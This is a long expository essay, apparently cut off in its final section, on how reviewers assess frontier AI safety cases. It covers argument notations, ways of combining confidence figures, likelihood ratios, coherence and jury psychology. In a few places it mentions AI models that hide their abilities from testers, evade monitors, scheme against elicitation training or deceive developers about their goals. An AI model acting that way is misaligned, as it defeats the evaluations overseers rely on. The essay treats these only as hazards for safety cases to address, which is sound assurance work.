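# How reviewers judge AI safety cases: narrative and probabilistic arguments compared

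## What a safety case is and the forms it can take

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms, and since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer writes the case, and someone else reviews it before a decision is made. It is unclear whether reviewers respond mainly to a coherent story or to explicit support for how probable the claims are.

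The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Until then, assurance in most industries had meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) treats a safety case as an assurance case about safety. Other assurance cases argue for different properties.

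*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers public access through an online account and allows for a year of improvement in how people prompt and equip the model. A safety case differs from a file of test results or a checklist of good practice because it includes an argument, in which the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

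The top-level claim of a safety case is the conclusion of the whole argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for cyber misuse in which the top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

### Who reviews a case, and for what decision

A review normally supports a decision about whether to release a model, license a plant or buy a system. For AI, the decision may also be whether to start or continue a training run. The reviewer advises the person or body making the decision, though a regulator can both review and decide.

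A safety case has several kinds of reader, who want different things from it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the writing team challenge its own case first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then third parties such as evaluation organisations or government agencies. Developers set out to show that their system is safe, so the paper argues that they need reviewers who try to show the opposite. Executives, who may have little technical background, make the final decision on release. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as checking compliance before approval and auditors as following the case across later versions of the system. When a company publishes its case, the public can read it too.

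### The two common notations

Most structured arguments use one of two notations. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from Adelard, the consultancy that developed CAE, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An argument describes how a claim connects to its support, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls these three elements goals, strategies and solutions, and adds symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In both notations, the author draws the elements as boxes and links them into a tree with the top-level claim at the root.

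Holloway's *Safety Case Notations*, a working paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives a small example. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe. One sub-goal is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard, and the strategy is to go through the three hazards one at a time. For one of them, the solution is a fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of parts could combine to produce the hazard. In CAE, the author would call each goal a "claim", the strategy an "argument" and the fault tree "evidence", but the reasoning would be the same.

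Reviewers can record their doubts as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot find software vulnerabilities and cites a test in which it found none. A vulnerability that someone had already found with the model's help would rebut the claim. A bug in the scoring program would undermine the evidence. If the test looked nothing like real software, that would undercut the inference from the test result to the claim, even if the score were correct.

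### One inability claim in three forms

Goemans and colleagues built their template around an inability argument, in which the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The alternatives are a control argument, in which safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, in which the system could do harm but consistently behaves well. In 2024 developers relied mostly on inability arguments, but they have more reason to use the other two as models become more capable.

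The template runs from a scenario (a technical novice uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure) to exercises that stand in for the real task, and from there to the model's score. Here is a simplified version for an imaginary model, written first as a narrative case:

> Even with the model's help, a technical novice cannot match an apprentice at finding software flaws. We tested the model on exercises that follow the steps of a real search, and it scored lower than an apprentice using only a search engine. We trained it further on worked examples, gave it tools and kept revising the instructions until extra effort no longer improved its score. We chose the exercises ourselves and had a commercial reason to pick ones it would fail, so outside experts checked our choice.

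The same content as a structured argument, without numbers:

- Claim: with the model's help, a technical novice does not reach an apprentice's level at finding software flaws.
- Argument: a model that fails representative exercises, after a full effort to draw out its ability, cannot give that help in practice.
  - Sub-claim A: the exercises represent a real search. Evidence: the outside experts' check.
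  - Sub-claim B: the model scored below the apprentice baseline. Evidence: the test results.
  - Sub-claim C: the testers drew out the model's full ability. Evidence: the record of further training, tools and revised instructions.
  - Defeater against A: the company had a commercial reason to choose exercises the model would fail.

To turn this into a probabilistic argument, the developer keeps the tree and attaches a confidence to each part. It might assign 0.9 to A and 0.85 to C (both figures are invented). B can have 1 because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a claim that merely reports a checked score follows directly from the evidence. If the three are independent and the argument step is certain, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 1 × 0.85, or 0.765. Barrett and colleagues annotate another part of the template in this way, again with illustrative figures: 0.6 that monitoring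 detects every novel attack within a day, 0.9 that the developer revises the safety case within five days, and 0.8 that the company takes the system offline within one more day.

People often overlook the tree, the middle form, when they frame the choice as narrative versus probabilistic. Turning the prose into a tree lets the reviewer challenge each part separately and see that the argument step can also be rejected, without adding any numbers. Adding probabilities to the tree brings no new evidence, but it makes the developer say where the doubt lies. In this example, the doubt is about the choice of exercises and the testers' effort, not the score. A study that compared only the prose and probabilistic versions would change the structure and add numbers at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had influenced the reviewers.

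AI researchers mostly use the middle form. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because tying test results to a numerical one would suggest a rigour that the field did not have. Their claims are binary and treated as wholly true once the evidence is in, but they mention assigning a probability to each claim as a possible improvement.

### Two senses of "narrative"

The word "narrative" causes a second confusion because it can refer to a format (continuous prose) or a quality (a coherent story whose parts fit together causally and leave no obvious gap). Either can occur without the other, though they often occur together.

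Holloway's paper shows that a safety case's format is only loosely tied to its content. It presents the control-system argument in five text versions, including ordinary prose, an outline and a two-column proof like those in school geometry. The ordinary prose version contains many numbers. For example, it gives the probability of the catastrophic hazard as less than one in a million per year and compares that with the permitted limit. A narrative case can therefore include quantitative claims.

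Diagrams can also work as stories. Emmet and Cleland (2002), in *Graphical Notations, Narratives and Persuasion*, describe the safety-case editor they built at Adelard and observe that simple notations "can be read as narrative". A reader moves from box to box and reconstructs an account of why the system is safe. Their tool combines diagrams with prose because they found that arguments get lost in long documents, while diagrams without text lack the "meat" needed to judge soundness. Stories with characters and a setting are also common in the profession. Menon and Rainer (2021), in *Stories and narratives in safety engineering*, find them in forms ranging from engineers' "war stories" to use cases.

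Coherence is the quality that matters for persuasion. A story has swayed a reviewer if the reviewer rates the same evidence higher when it is arranged more coherently. To test for this, an experimenter would give one group the test results and known gaps as loose findings, give another group the same material as a connected causal account, and compare the ratings. Keeping the evidence the same is harder than it looks, because the connected version may also explain why the exercises resemble real attacks. Its readers would then have an extra reason to believe the claim, and a higher rating might be correct. A coherent arrangement can also help a reviewer notice a real link in the evidence. A higher rating is therefore a sign that the story influenced reviewers, but not that it misled them. Ratings that rose just as much for a case with a serious flaw would show error. The matching test for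 probabilistic support is whether ratings change when the probabilities change and the story stays the same.

In 2008, Holloway knew of no adequate experiment on safety case notations and thought one would be very difficult. It would have to settle, among other questions, whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. Convincing them of a false claim seems clearly worse when the AI system is dangerous, though a reviewer who rejects every case is useless.

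### Where a probability can appear

The phrase "the case gives a probability" is also ambiguous. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, distinguish three places where a probability can appear.

A probability can be part of the claim, as in "the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a billion dollars of damage is at most 1% a year". It can also express confidence in the claim, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If such forecasts have turned out wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster could add that they are 95% confident. That 95% describes the forecasting and the reasons behind it, whereas the forecast describes the weather and could itself be a probability. A safety case is likewise a forecast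 of how a system will behave after release, so a reviewer can ask both what it predicts and how far to trust the prediction.

Third, probabilities can enter a safety case indirectly, when the developer shows compliance with a standard that specifies the probabilities that go with compliance. Car makers can use ISO 26262 for their electronics, and aircraft software teams can use DO-178C. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Feakins and colleagues see a possible beginning in the safety levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have defined for their models, but no industry standard supports those levels yet.

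Developers can trade the strength of a claim against their confidence in it. One company might claim with modest confidence that its model poses no cyber risk. Another might be nearly certain, but claim only that the risk is below some figure. The second company's system could be the more dangerous one despite the higher confidence, so a reviewer cannot rank two cases by their confidence figures without reading the claims.

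The engineering examples carry over least well to AI when a claim includes a number. In Holloway's example, engineers calculate the frequency of a hazard from a fault tree and state it in the claim. Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could reliably check a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold. A number in an AI safety case is therefore more likely to be someone's judgement of how confident they are, and a reviewer has reason to treat it differently from a failure rate.

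### Why AI developers adopted safety cases, and what safety engineers object to

AI companies were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Goemans and colleagues note that these tests rested on an unstated argument for safety, and that a safety case states the argument so that others can challenge it. Buhl and colleagues add that safety cases are flexible because a developer can use whatever methods suit the system, which helps when methods go out of date quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company policies for managing severe risks, and the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Outside reviewers have since examined published assessments from both companies.

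Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say such cases give false assurance. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists the problems of confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and cases written as mere paperwork, and seeks to fix them with a better process rather than new notations.

AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that this justification holds only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind that record, and that they mostly have not. In those industries, engineers base a safety case on a systematic search for hazards and maintain it from the start of design until the system is retired. The AI versions concentrate on the moment of deployment. Feakins and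 colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes did not crash.

They also fault the cyber template for placing evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. Adelard's guide allows this shortcut where the reasoning is straightforward, so it is debatable whether the template misuses the notation. But reasoning about attacks that nobody has yet seen is not straightforward, so the template still needs an argument there.

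Part of the departure may be unavoidable. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas classical safety cases assume a specified design and known ways to fail. So no one can complete a list of hazards in advance. But developers do choose the training data and methods, and could document those choices as they make them. Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN case along these lines for two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. The evidence comes from development, deployment and the period after release. A reviewer of such a case could ask why the developer left certain material in the training data, whereas a reviewer of a case that begins at deployment can ask little more than whether the tests were good enough.

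## What probability theory asks of a reviewer

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that several claims are all true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim. Adding a claim can lower this probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because the original claims must still all be true. For two claims A and B, the probability of both is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and that second factor cannot exceed 1.

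Adding detail to a story makes it feel more plausible, even though an added claim cannot raise the probability that the whole story is true. Suppose a developer writes that attackers will gain little from its model, then adds that this is because the model fails at long tasks, and that it fails at them because it loses track of its earlier steps. The longer account is easier to picture and gives a mechanism, but it makes three claims instead of one. Readers who judge it more probable than the short account commit the conjunction fallacy, a common error.

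The rule applies to the account as a whole, but a reviewer mostly cares about the top-level claim that attackers gain little from the model. That claim might be true for a reason the developer never thought of. The added detail can also be useful, because if the developer has evidence that the model loses track of its steps, that evidence may raise the probability that attackers gain little. The rule matters most when a case relies on every part of the account at once, because the support for the top-level claim is then only as probable as all the parts being true together.

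### How small doubts add up

The shutdown argument that Barrett and colleagues annotated with probabilities relies on every one of its parts. Within seven days of a new type of attack, the company must detect it, revise the safety case and take the model offline. Each of these three steps is a sub-claim with its own side-claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. One side-claim, for example, is that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The seventh part is the claim that the three steps follow one another without delay.

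Barrett and colleagues combined the seven confidences using two methods from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. The product method multiplies the confidences. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. If each confidence is 0.993, the product is 0.993 to the seventh power, or about 0.95. The seven doubts of 0.007 add up to 0.049, which also leaves about 0.95.

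| Confidence in each component | Number of components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.993 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of seven components, multiplying the probabilities gives 70% for the conclusion and the sum-of-doubts method gives 65%, both well below the 95% the reviewer might expect. A case with fifty components, still small by engineering standards, gives the same results even if the reviewer is 99.3% sure of each. With the lower figures that Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration, which run from 0.6 to 0.9, the product is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives no support.

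Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in such components, one of which is a prediction that executives will switch off a profitable system. They add that even 95% confidence in the whole argument could be too low where the possible harm is severe.

Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because a developer that writes down an eighth condition gets a lower figure than a rival that overlooked it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the assessor to raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. A developer that wants to release its model also has a motive to adjust generously, so a reviewer should ask for the unadjusted figure.

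### Dependence between the parts

The product method assumes that the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others. Barrett and colleagues list the same assumption for the sum-of-doubts method, which does not need it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) identifies the method as the Fréchet lower bound, a standard result that holds however the components depend on each other. Where doubts overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so the true doubt may be smaller than the sum but never larger. For seven components at 0.95, the probability that all are true is therefore between 0.65 and 0.95. The product, 0.70, is near the bottom of that range.

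The steps in the shutdown argument are unlikely to be independent. The same team and budget might serve detection, revision and removal, so a well-run company would probably manage all three and a badly run one would fail at several. Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities then understates the chance that everything works.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the wording of the sub-claims already deals with part of this problem. The developer promises to revise the safety case within five days *of detecting an attack*, so the figure for revision is a probability given detection. The conjunction rule multiplies such conditional probabilities, which gives about 0.22 for the three steps and, with the seventh component included, the 0.17 above. These products are exact only if the person who supplied each figure actually imagined the earlier steps succeeding.

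In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby stop recommending either method for general use. Both methods always give lower results as an argument grows, and the results hardly reflect the argument's structure. An author may divide a claim because every part is necessary or because different kinds of evidence each support the whole claim, and these two cases require different calculations.

When independent lines of evidence support the same claim, a reviewer multiplies the doubts rather than the confidences. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The claim remains in doubt only if both methods leave it in doubt, so the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

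This gain depends entirely on independence. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two lines are independent and sufficient, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is odd, since the test results would still stand if the two lines overlapped. The formula is best read as a warning against claiming independence lightly.

Suppose an AI developer is 80% confident that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and 80% confident that monitoring would stop one. If the two arguments fail independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one holds. But a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to evade monitors. If the arguments always fail together, the chance stays at 80%. Positive dependence like this weakens a case built on parallel arguments, though it strengthens one that needs every claim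 to be true.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the relationship matters with three sub-claims held at confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
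| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns | Highest single confidence | 0.90 |
| Independent lines of support | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

A reviewer who sees only the three figures and a total cannot check the total. The author also has to explain why the sub-claims belong together, and usually does so in prose.

### What a passed test is worth

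A reviewer also needs a figure for each piece of evidence. For a test, this should be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, the reviewer converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose a model is claimed to be unable to find serious software flaws, and it scores below the danger threshold in a capability test. To use invented figures, a model without the ability would score that low 95% of the time. A model with the ability would still do so 30% of the time, because the testers gave it poor instructions or the exercises were unlike real software. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.30, or about 3.2. A reviewer who began 50% confident in the claim, which is odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of 3.2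 to 1, or 76%. If better testing cut the 30% to 5%, the ratio would be 19 and the same reviewer would reach 95%.

A reviewer who was already 90% sure before the weaker test would reach 97%. Most of that confidence was there beforehand, and the evidence is the same as for the undecided reviewer who reached 76%, even though 97% looks more impressive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn about this and want assessors to compare confidence before and after the evidence, for example by subtracting one from the other. By that measure, the test added 26 percentage points to the undecided reviewer's confidence and 7 to the confident reviewer's. The likelihood ratio is the same for both, which makes it easier for people who start from different opinions to discuss.

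Bloomfield and Rushby work through a software example, also with made-up inputs. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Their inputs imply about 98.5% confidence that the software is correct before any test, and a pass raises this only to 99.49%. The test is weak largely because of its oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is right. When the assessors first require a specification that is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13.33% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

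A second test adds most when its result would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first result. The reviewer who is 76% confident would gain little from rerunning the same exercises, because a capable model that failed them once would probably fail again. If it would fail again 90% of the time, and a model without the ability 99% of the time, a second failure raises the reviewer's confidence only to 78%. If another team instead writes new exercises that a capable model would fail only 40% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time, a failure on those raises it to 88%.

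For AI, it is hard to estimate the chance that a dangerous model would pass a test. Testers can estimate it partly by training a model to have the dangerous ability, or to hide it, and checking whether the test detects the ability. Otherwise the estimate is a judgement, which a reviewer can still ask about directly, as outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case have done. A developer who reports a low score without discussing how a capable model might have got it has left out one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

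### When a coherent account is evidence

Likelihood ratios also help show when coherence is a sign of truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who all tell the same story without ever having spoken to each other. Their agreement would be very unlikely if the story were false, so it can justify much more confidence than any one witness could.

According to Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005), this reasoning works only if each witness has at least some credibility alone and the witnesses report independently. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50% and hears three matching reports. If the reports are independent and each is three times as probable if the story is true as if it is false, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%. If two of the witnesses copied the third, the same agreement raises the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75%. If all three would have told the story whether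 or not it was true, the same agreement should leave the reviewer at 50%.

A safety case usually has one author, the developer, who selects the tests, explains the results and removes inconsistencies before anyone else reads it. A reviewer should therefore expect a competently written case to be consistent whether or not the system is safe. Agreement between the developer's tests, an outside laboratory's tests and records of real use is better evidence, though a laboratory that borrows the developer's exercises is only partly independent.

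The more coherent of two accounts is not always the more probable, even when their sources are independent and credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) prove in *Bayesian Epistemology* that this is true for every measure of coherence, even when the accounts start out equally probable and come from equally reliable sources. Olsson proves a similar result.

A small example shows why. Take an account made up of three claims, each from an independent source. Let *a*₀ be the starting probability that all three are true, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ the probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false. Let *x* be 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of each source's report. After all three reports, the probability that the whole account is true is

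*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³).

Two accounts, S and T, each make three claims and have a 10% starting chance of being wholly true. In S, there is a 20% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 70% chance that all three are. In T, the chances of one, two and three false claims are 10%, 70% and 10%. With good sources (a likelihood ratio of 10), S rises to 83% and T to 85%. With poor sources (a ratio of 1.25), S is the more probable, at 16% to T's 15%. So whichever account a measure ranks as more coherent, it will be the less probable of the two at some level of source reliability.

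The differences in this example are small, and in practice a reviewer will learn more by asking where the parts of the case came from than by measuring how well they fit together. Incoherence is easier to interpret than coherence, because a contradiction shows that at least one statement in the case is false.

### Splitting a danger into stages

Numbers can mislead as well. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a mistake he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster lists the stages that must occur before some outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. With enough stages, almost anything looks improbable. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination the following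 year.

Yudkowsky identified several errors behind such estimates. People do not properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, so they miss that this would often show their view of the situation was wrong. They avoid probabilities close to 1, even for stages that are nearly certain. They also forget that the outcome could happen in another way.

A developer might estimate the risk that someone uses its model in a serious attack by multiplying the probabilities of six stages. The attacker must choose this model, get past its safeguards, obtain useful help, complete the preparations, avoid the police and carry out the attack. At 30% for each stage, the risk is about 1 in 1,400. But anyone who has got past the safeguards is probably skilled and determined. If the last four stages therefore have probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 80%, the risk is about 1 in 41, over thirty times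 higher. Other routes to the same harm would add to the risk.

The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown argument, but the bias is in the opposite direction. Here the author multiplies the probabilities of steps towards disaster, so each extra step makes the system look safer, whereas each extra condition for safety in the shutdown argument made it look less safe. A reviewer needs to check whether the author has split up the conditions for safety or the steps towards disaster.

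Defenders of decomposition reply that it exposes assumptions. A reviewer can hardly argue with a bare estimate of 1 in 1,400, but once it is split into steps, they can easily ask why the chance of completing the preparations is only 30% for someone who already has expert help. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures for their cyber case, but concluded that trying to produce them can improve a case. Bloomfield and Rushby think that filling in probabilities forces people to consider how claims depend on one another, and that this can matter more than the values.

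This is a good reason to write the stages down, but it does not make the product reliable. The reviewer still has to insist that each figure assume the earlier stages have happened, and to ask about other routes. Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the whole risk also helps, because a large gap means that at least one of them needs revision.

### NASA's test of confidence calculations

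Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst diagrams the relevant variables and states how the probability of each depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which lets an analyst record belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. One used weighted averages.

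Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the output remained plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had one that was hard to vary.

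In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. One variant had 21 hazards, with strong evidence for nearly all of them. The technique rated the support for the overall safety claim at 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, the rating fell only to 0.765, and the technique still counted the argument as acceptable. A real system with one uncontrolled hazard could kill people even if its engineers had dealt well with the other twenty.

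Three techniques gave results that depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. In the same example, Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about its behaviour. The rating dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, which changed the result from acceptance of the argument to rejection. AI developers could reasonably count "cyber misuse" as one hazard or as twenty, so this flaw would be at least as serious for them.

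Other failures were specific to one technique:

- In a belief network for system safety, the original authors had 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86.4%.
- A questionnaire about the trustworthiness of a hazard log asked whether there was information on the staff's competence. Records proving that the engineers were incompetent would count as a yes, so the log could earn a very high rating.
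- A network that considered the frequency and severity of failures separately gave identical results for two imaginary systems, although the total risk of one was 100,000 times that of the other.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work. Most proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer. One included an experiment with 31 master's students, but the researchers used the students' judgements both to set the technique's parameters and to assess it. Another included a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but the survey did not measure whether it did.

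Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had justified relying on these techniques to decide whether a critical system should enter service. They did not claim that probability theory was wrong. A single counterexample shows that a plausible result in one example proves little, though it cannot show how often a technique fails. They suggested checking whether different analysts get similar results, whether the result survives harmless changes to the argument, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. The first two checks need only analysts and arguments, but the third is mostly infeasible for frontier AI because so few safety cases have been through enough years of use.

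### Why Assurance 2.0 puts the argument before the number

Assurance 2.0 tries to avoid these failures by delaying the probability calculation until the argument has been judged sound and its authors have dealt with the objections to it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, the search for objections (called defeaters), and the risks that remain.

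Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of soundness is close to proof. They want the sub-claims and side-claim at each step to guarantee the parent claim wherever possible. If an engineer argues that a system is safe because the team has controlled each hazard on a list, the step needs a side-claim that the list is complete and that the team considered hazards in combination. Without it, the sub-claims only suggest the conclusion, and the step contains an unstated doubt. Evidence cannot be certain in the way logic can, so assessors weigh it using measures like the likelihood ratio and, if it is strong enough, treat the claim it supports as a premise.

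The reason for this order is that a number cannot make up for a missing step in the argument. If the list of hazards is incomplete, high confidence that every listed hazard is controlled is no evidence that the others are. An average can also hide the problem, as it did with NASA's 21 hazards. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor would reject the sub-claim with worthless evidence, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated a total. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same answer to the example about the completeness of the hazard list. They add that their formula would in any case multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so if that confidence were tiny, the result would be too.

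That answers the particular counterexamples, but it leaves much to a yes-or-no human judgement. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for how strong evidence must be. A case can therefore fail because one sub-claim falls just below an assessor's private cut-off, even though a slightly stronger one would have counted as true. Bloomfield and Rushby partly address this by using probabilities after the judgement to find accepted claims that are weaker than the rest. They also use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, especially for less critical systems. But they defend the method with reasoning and worked examples, not the evidence from ordinary analysts that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

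The approach is also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Assurance 2.0 for AI safety frameworks but warn that current methods lack the theories needed to adequately assure how AI systems behave. Such a theory connects a measurement to a useful conclusion. Aviation engineers have one that connects a certain level of test coverage to the absence of unreachable code, but AI developers have no accepted theory that connects a low score on a set of exercises to an attacker's inability to get help from the model. A strict reviewer would therefore often have to stop at that step, before estimating any probability.

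### Asking language models for the numbers

Even when an argument is sound, someone has to estimate its probabilities, and many of these concern future events for which no direct data exist. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had neither the time nor the access to recruit experts, so they ran it with copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a language model.

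Barrett and colleagues set up 50 copies of the model and distributed 40 roles among them, such as economist or policy analyst. They set the model to vary its responses widely, to get a range of views. Each copy read a description of the event and gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the procedure stopped. Otherwise every copy received a summary of the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had stayed steady between rounds.

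The validation used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had appeared after 1 December 2023, later than the model's training data, and had known outcomes. The model panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The humans could draw on newer information, since their final forecasts sometimes came more than six months after the model's data ended. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

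A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing a wet day from a dry one. The model panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, which can improve calibration while making the forecasts less informative. A safety case reviewer would also want to know how well the panel separated the events that happened from those that did not.

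Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to prove justified. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may stay secret and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the further training that testers use to bring out its abilities, received 19%. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points.

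Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human judgement, because a third party can rerun the procedure and check the figure. That helps with auditing, but as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always answers "medium" is also repeatable. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. The weighting favours steadiness, but a forecaster can be steady without being accurate. Seven estimates within 11 points of each other also give a safety team little help in deciding which defeater to investigate first, which was one purpose of the exercise.

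The validation also covered a different kind of question. Metaculus questions have dates and clear outcomes, whereas the claim that "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" may never be settled. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one with current information could well forecast better, but there would still be no outcomes to check its forecasts against. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to rely on human experts for the time being, alone or with help from models. A reviewer given a figure by any such panel can still ask what evidence its members saw and what result would have changed their minds.

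## Experiments on how people weigh stories and numbers

People often depart from the rules of probability when they hear a good story. Psychologists have studied this mostly with mock jurors, students, physicians and readers of health messages. None of them were reviewing an AI system, so the results show errors that reviewers could make but don't measure how often reviewers make them.

### How jurors turn evidence into a story

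In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors reach a verdict by building a story about what happened. They explain this "story model" in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993). Witnesses testify in an order that has little to do with the order of events, each saw only part of what happened, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. Jurors cope by building a causal account, and they base the verdict on it instead of the original evidence.

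A juror builds the story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a story should contain: something that sets events off, people with goals, actions that follow from those goals, and consequences. The juror may fill gaps in the testimony by inference. If several stories are possible, the juror normally accepts the most coherent one, meaning the most complete, consistent and plausible.

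The juror then learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions and looks for the one that best fits the story. For example, the law of self-defence may require that the defendant could not escape, so the juror must decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts. If the story does not meet every requirement for a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

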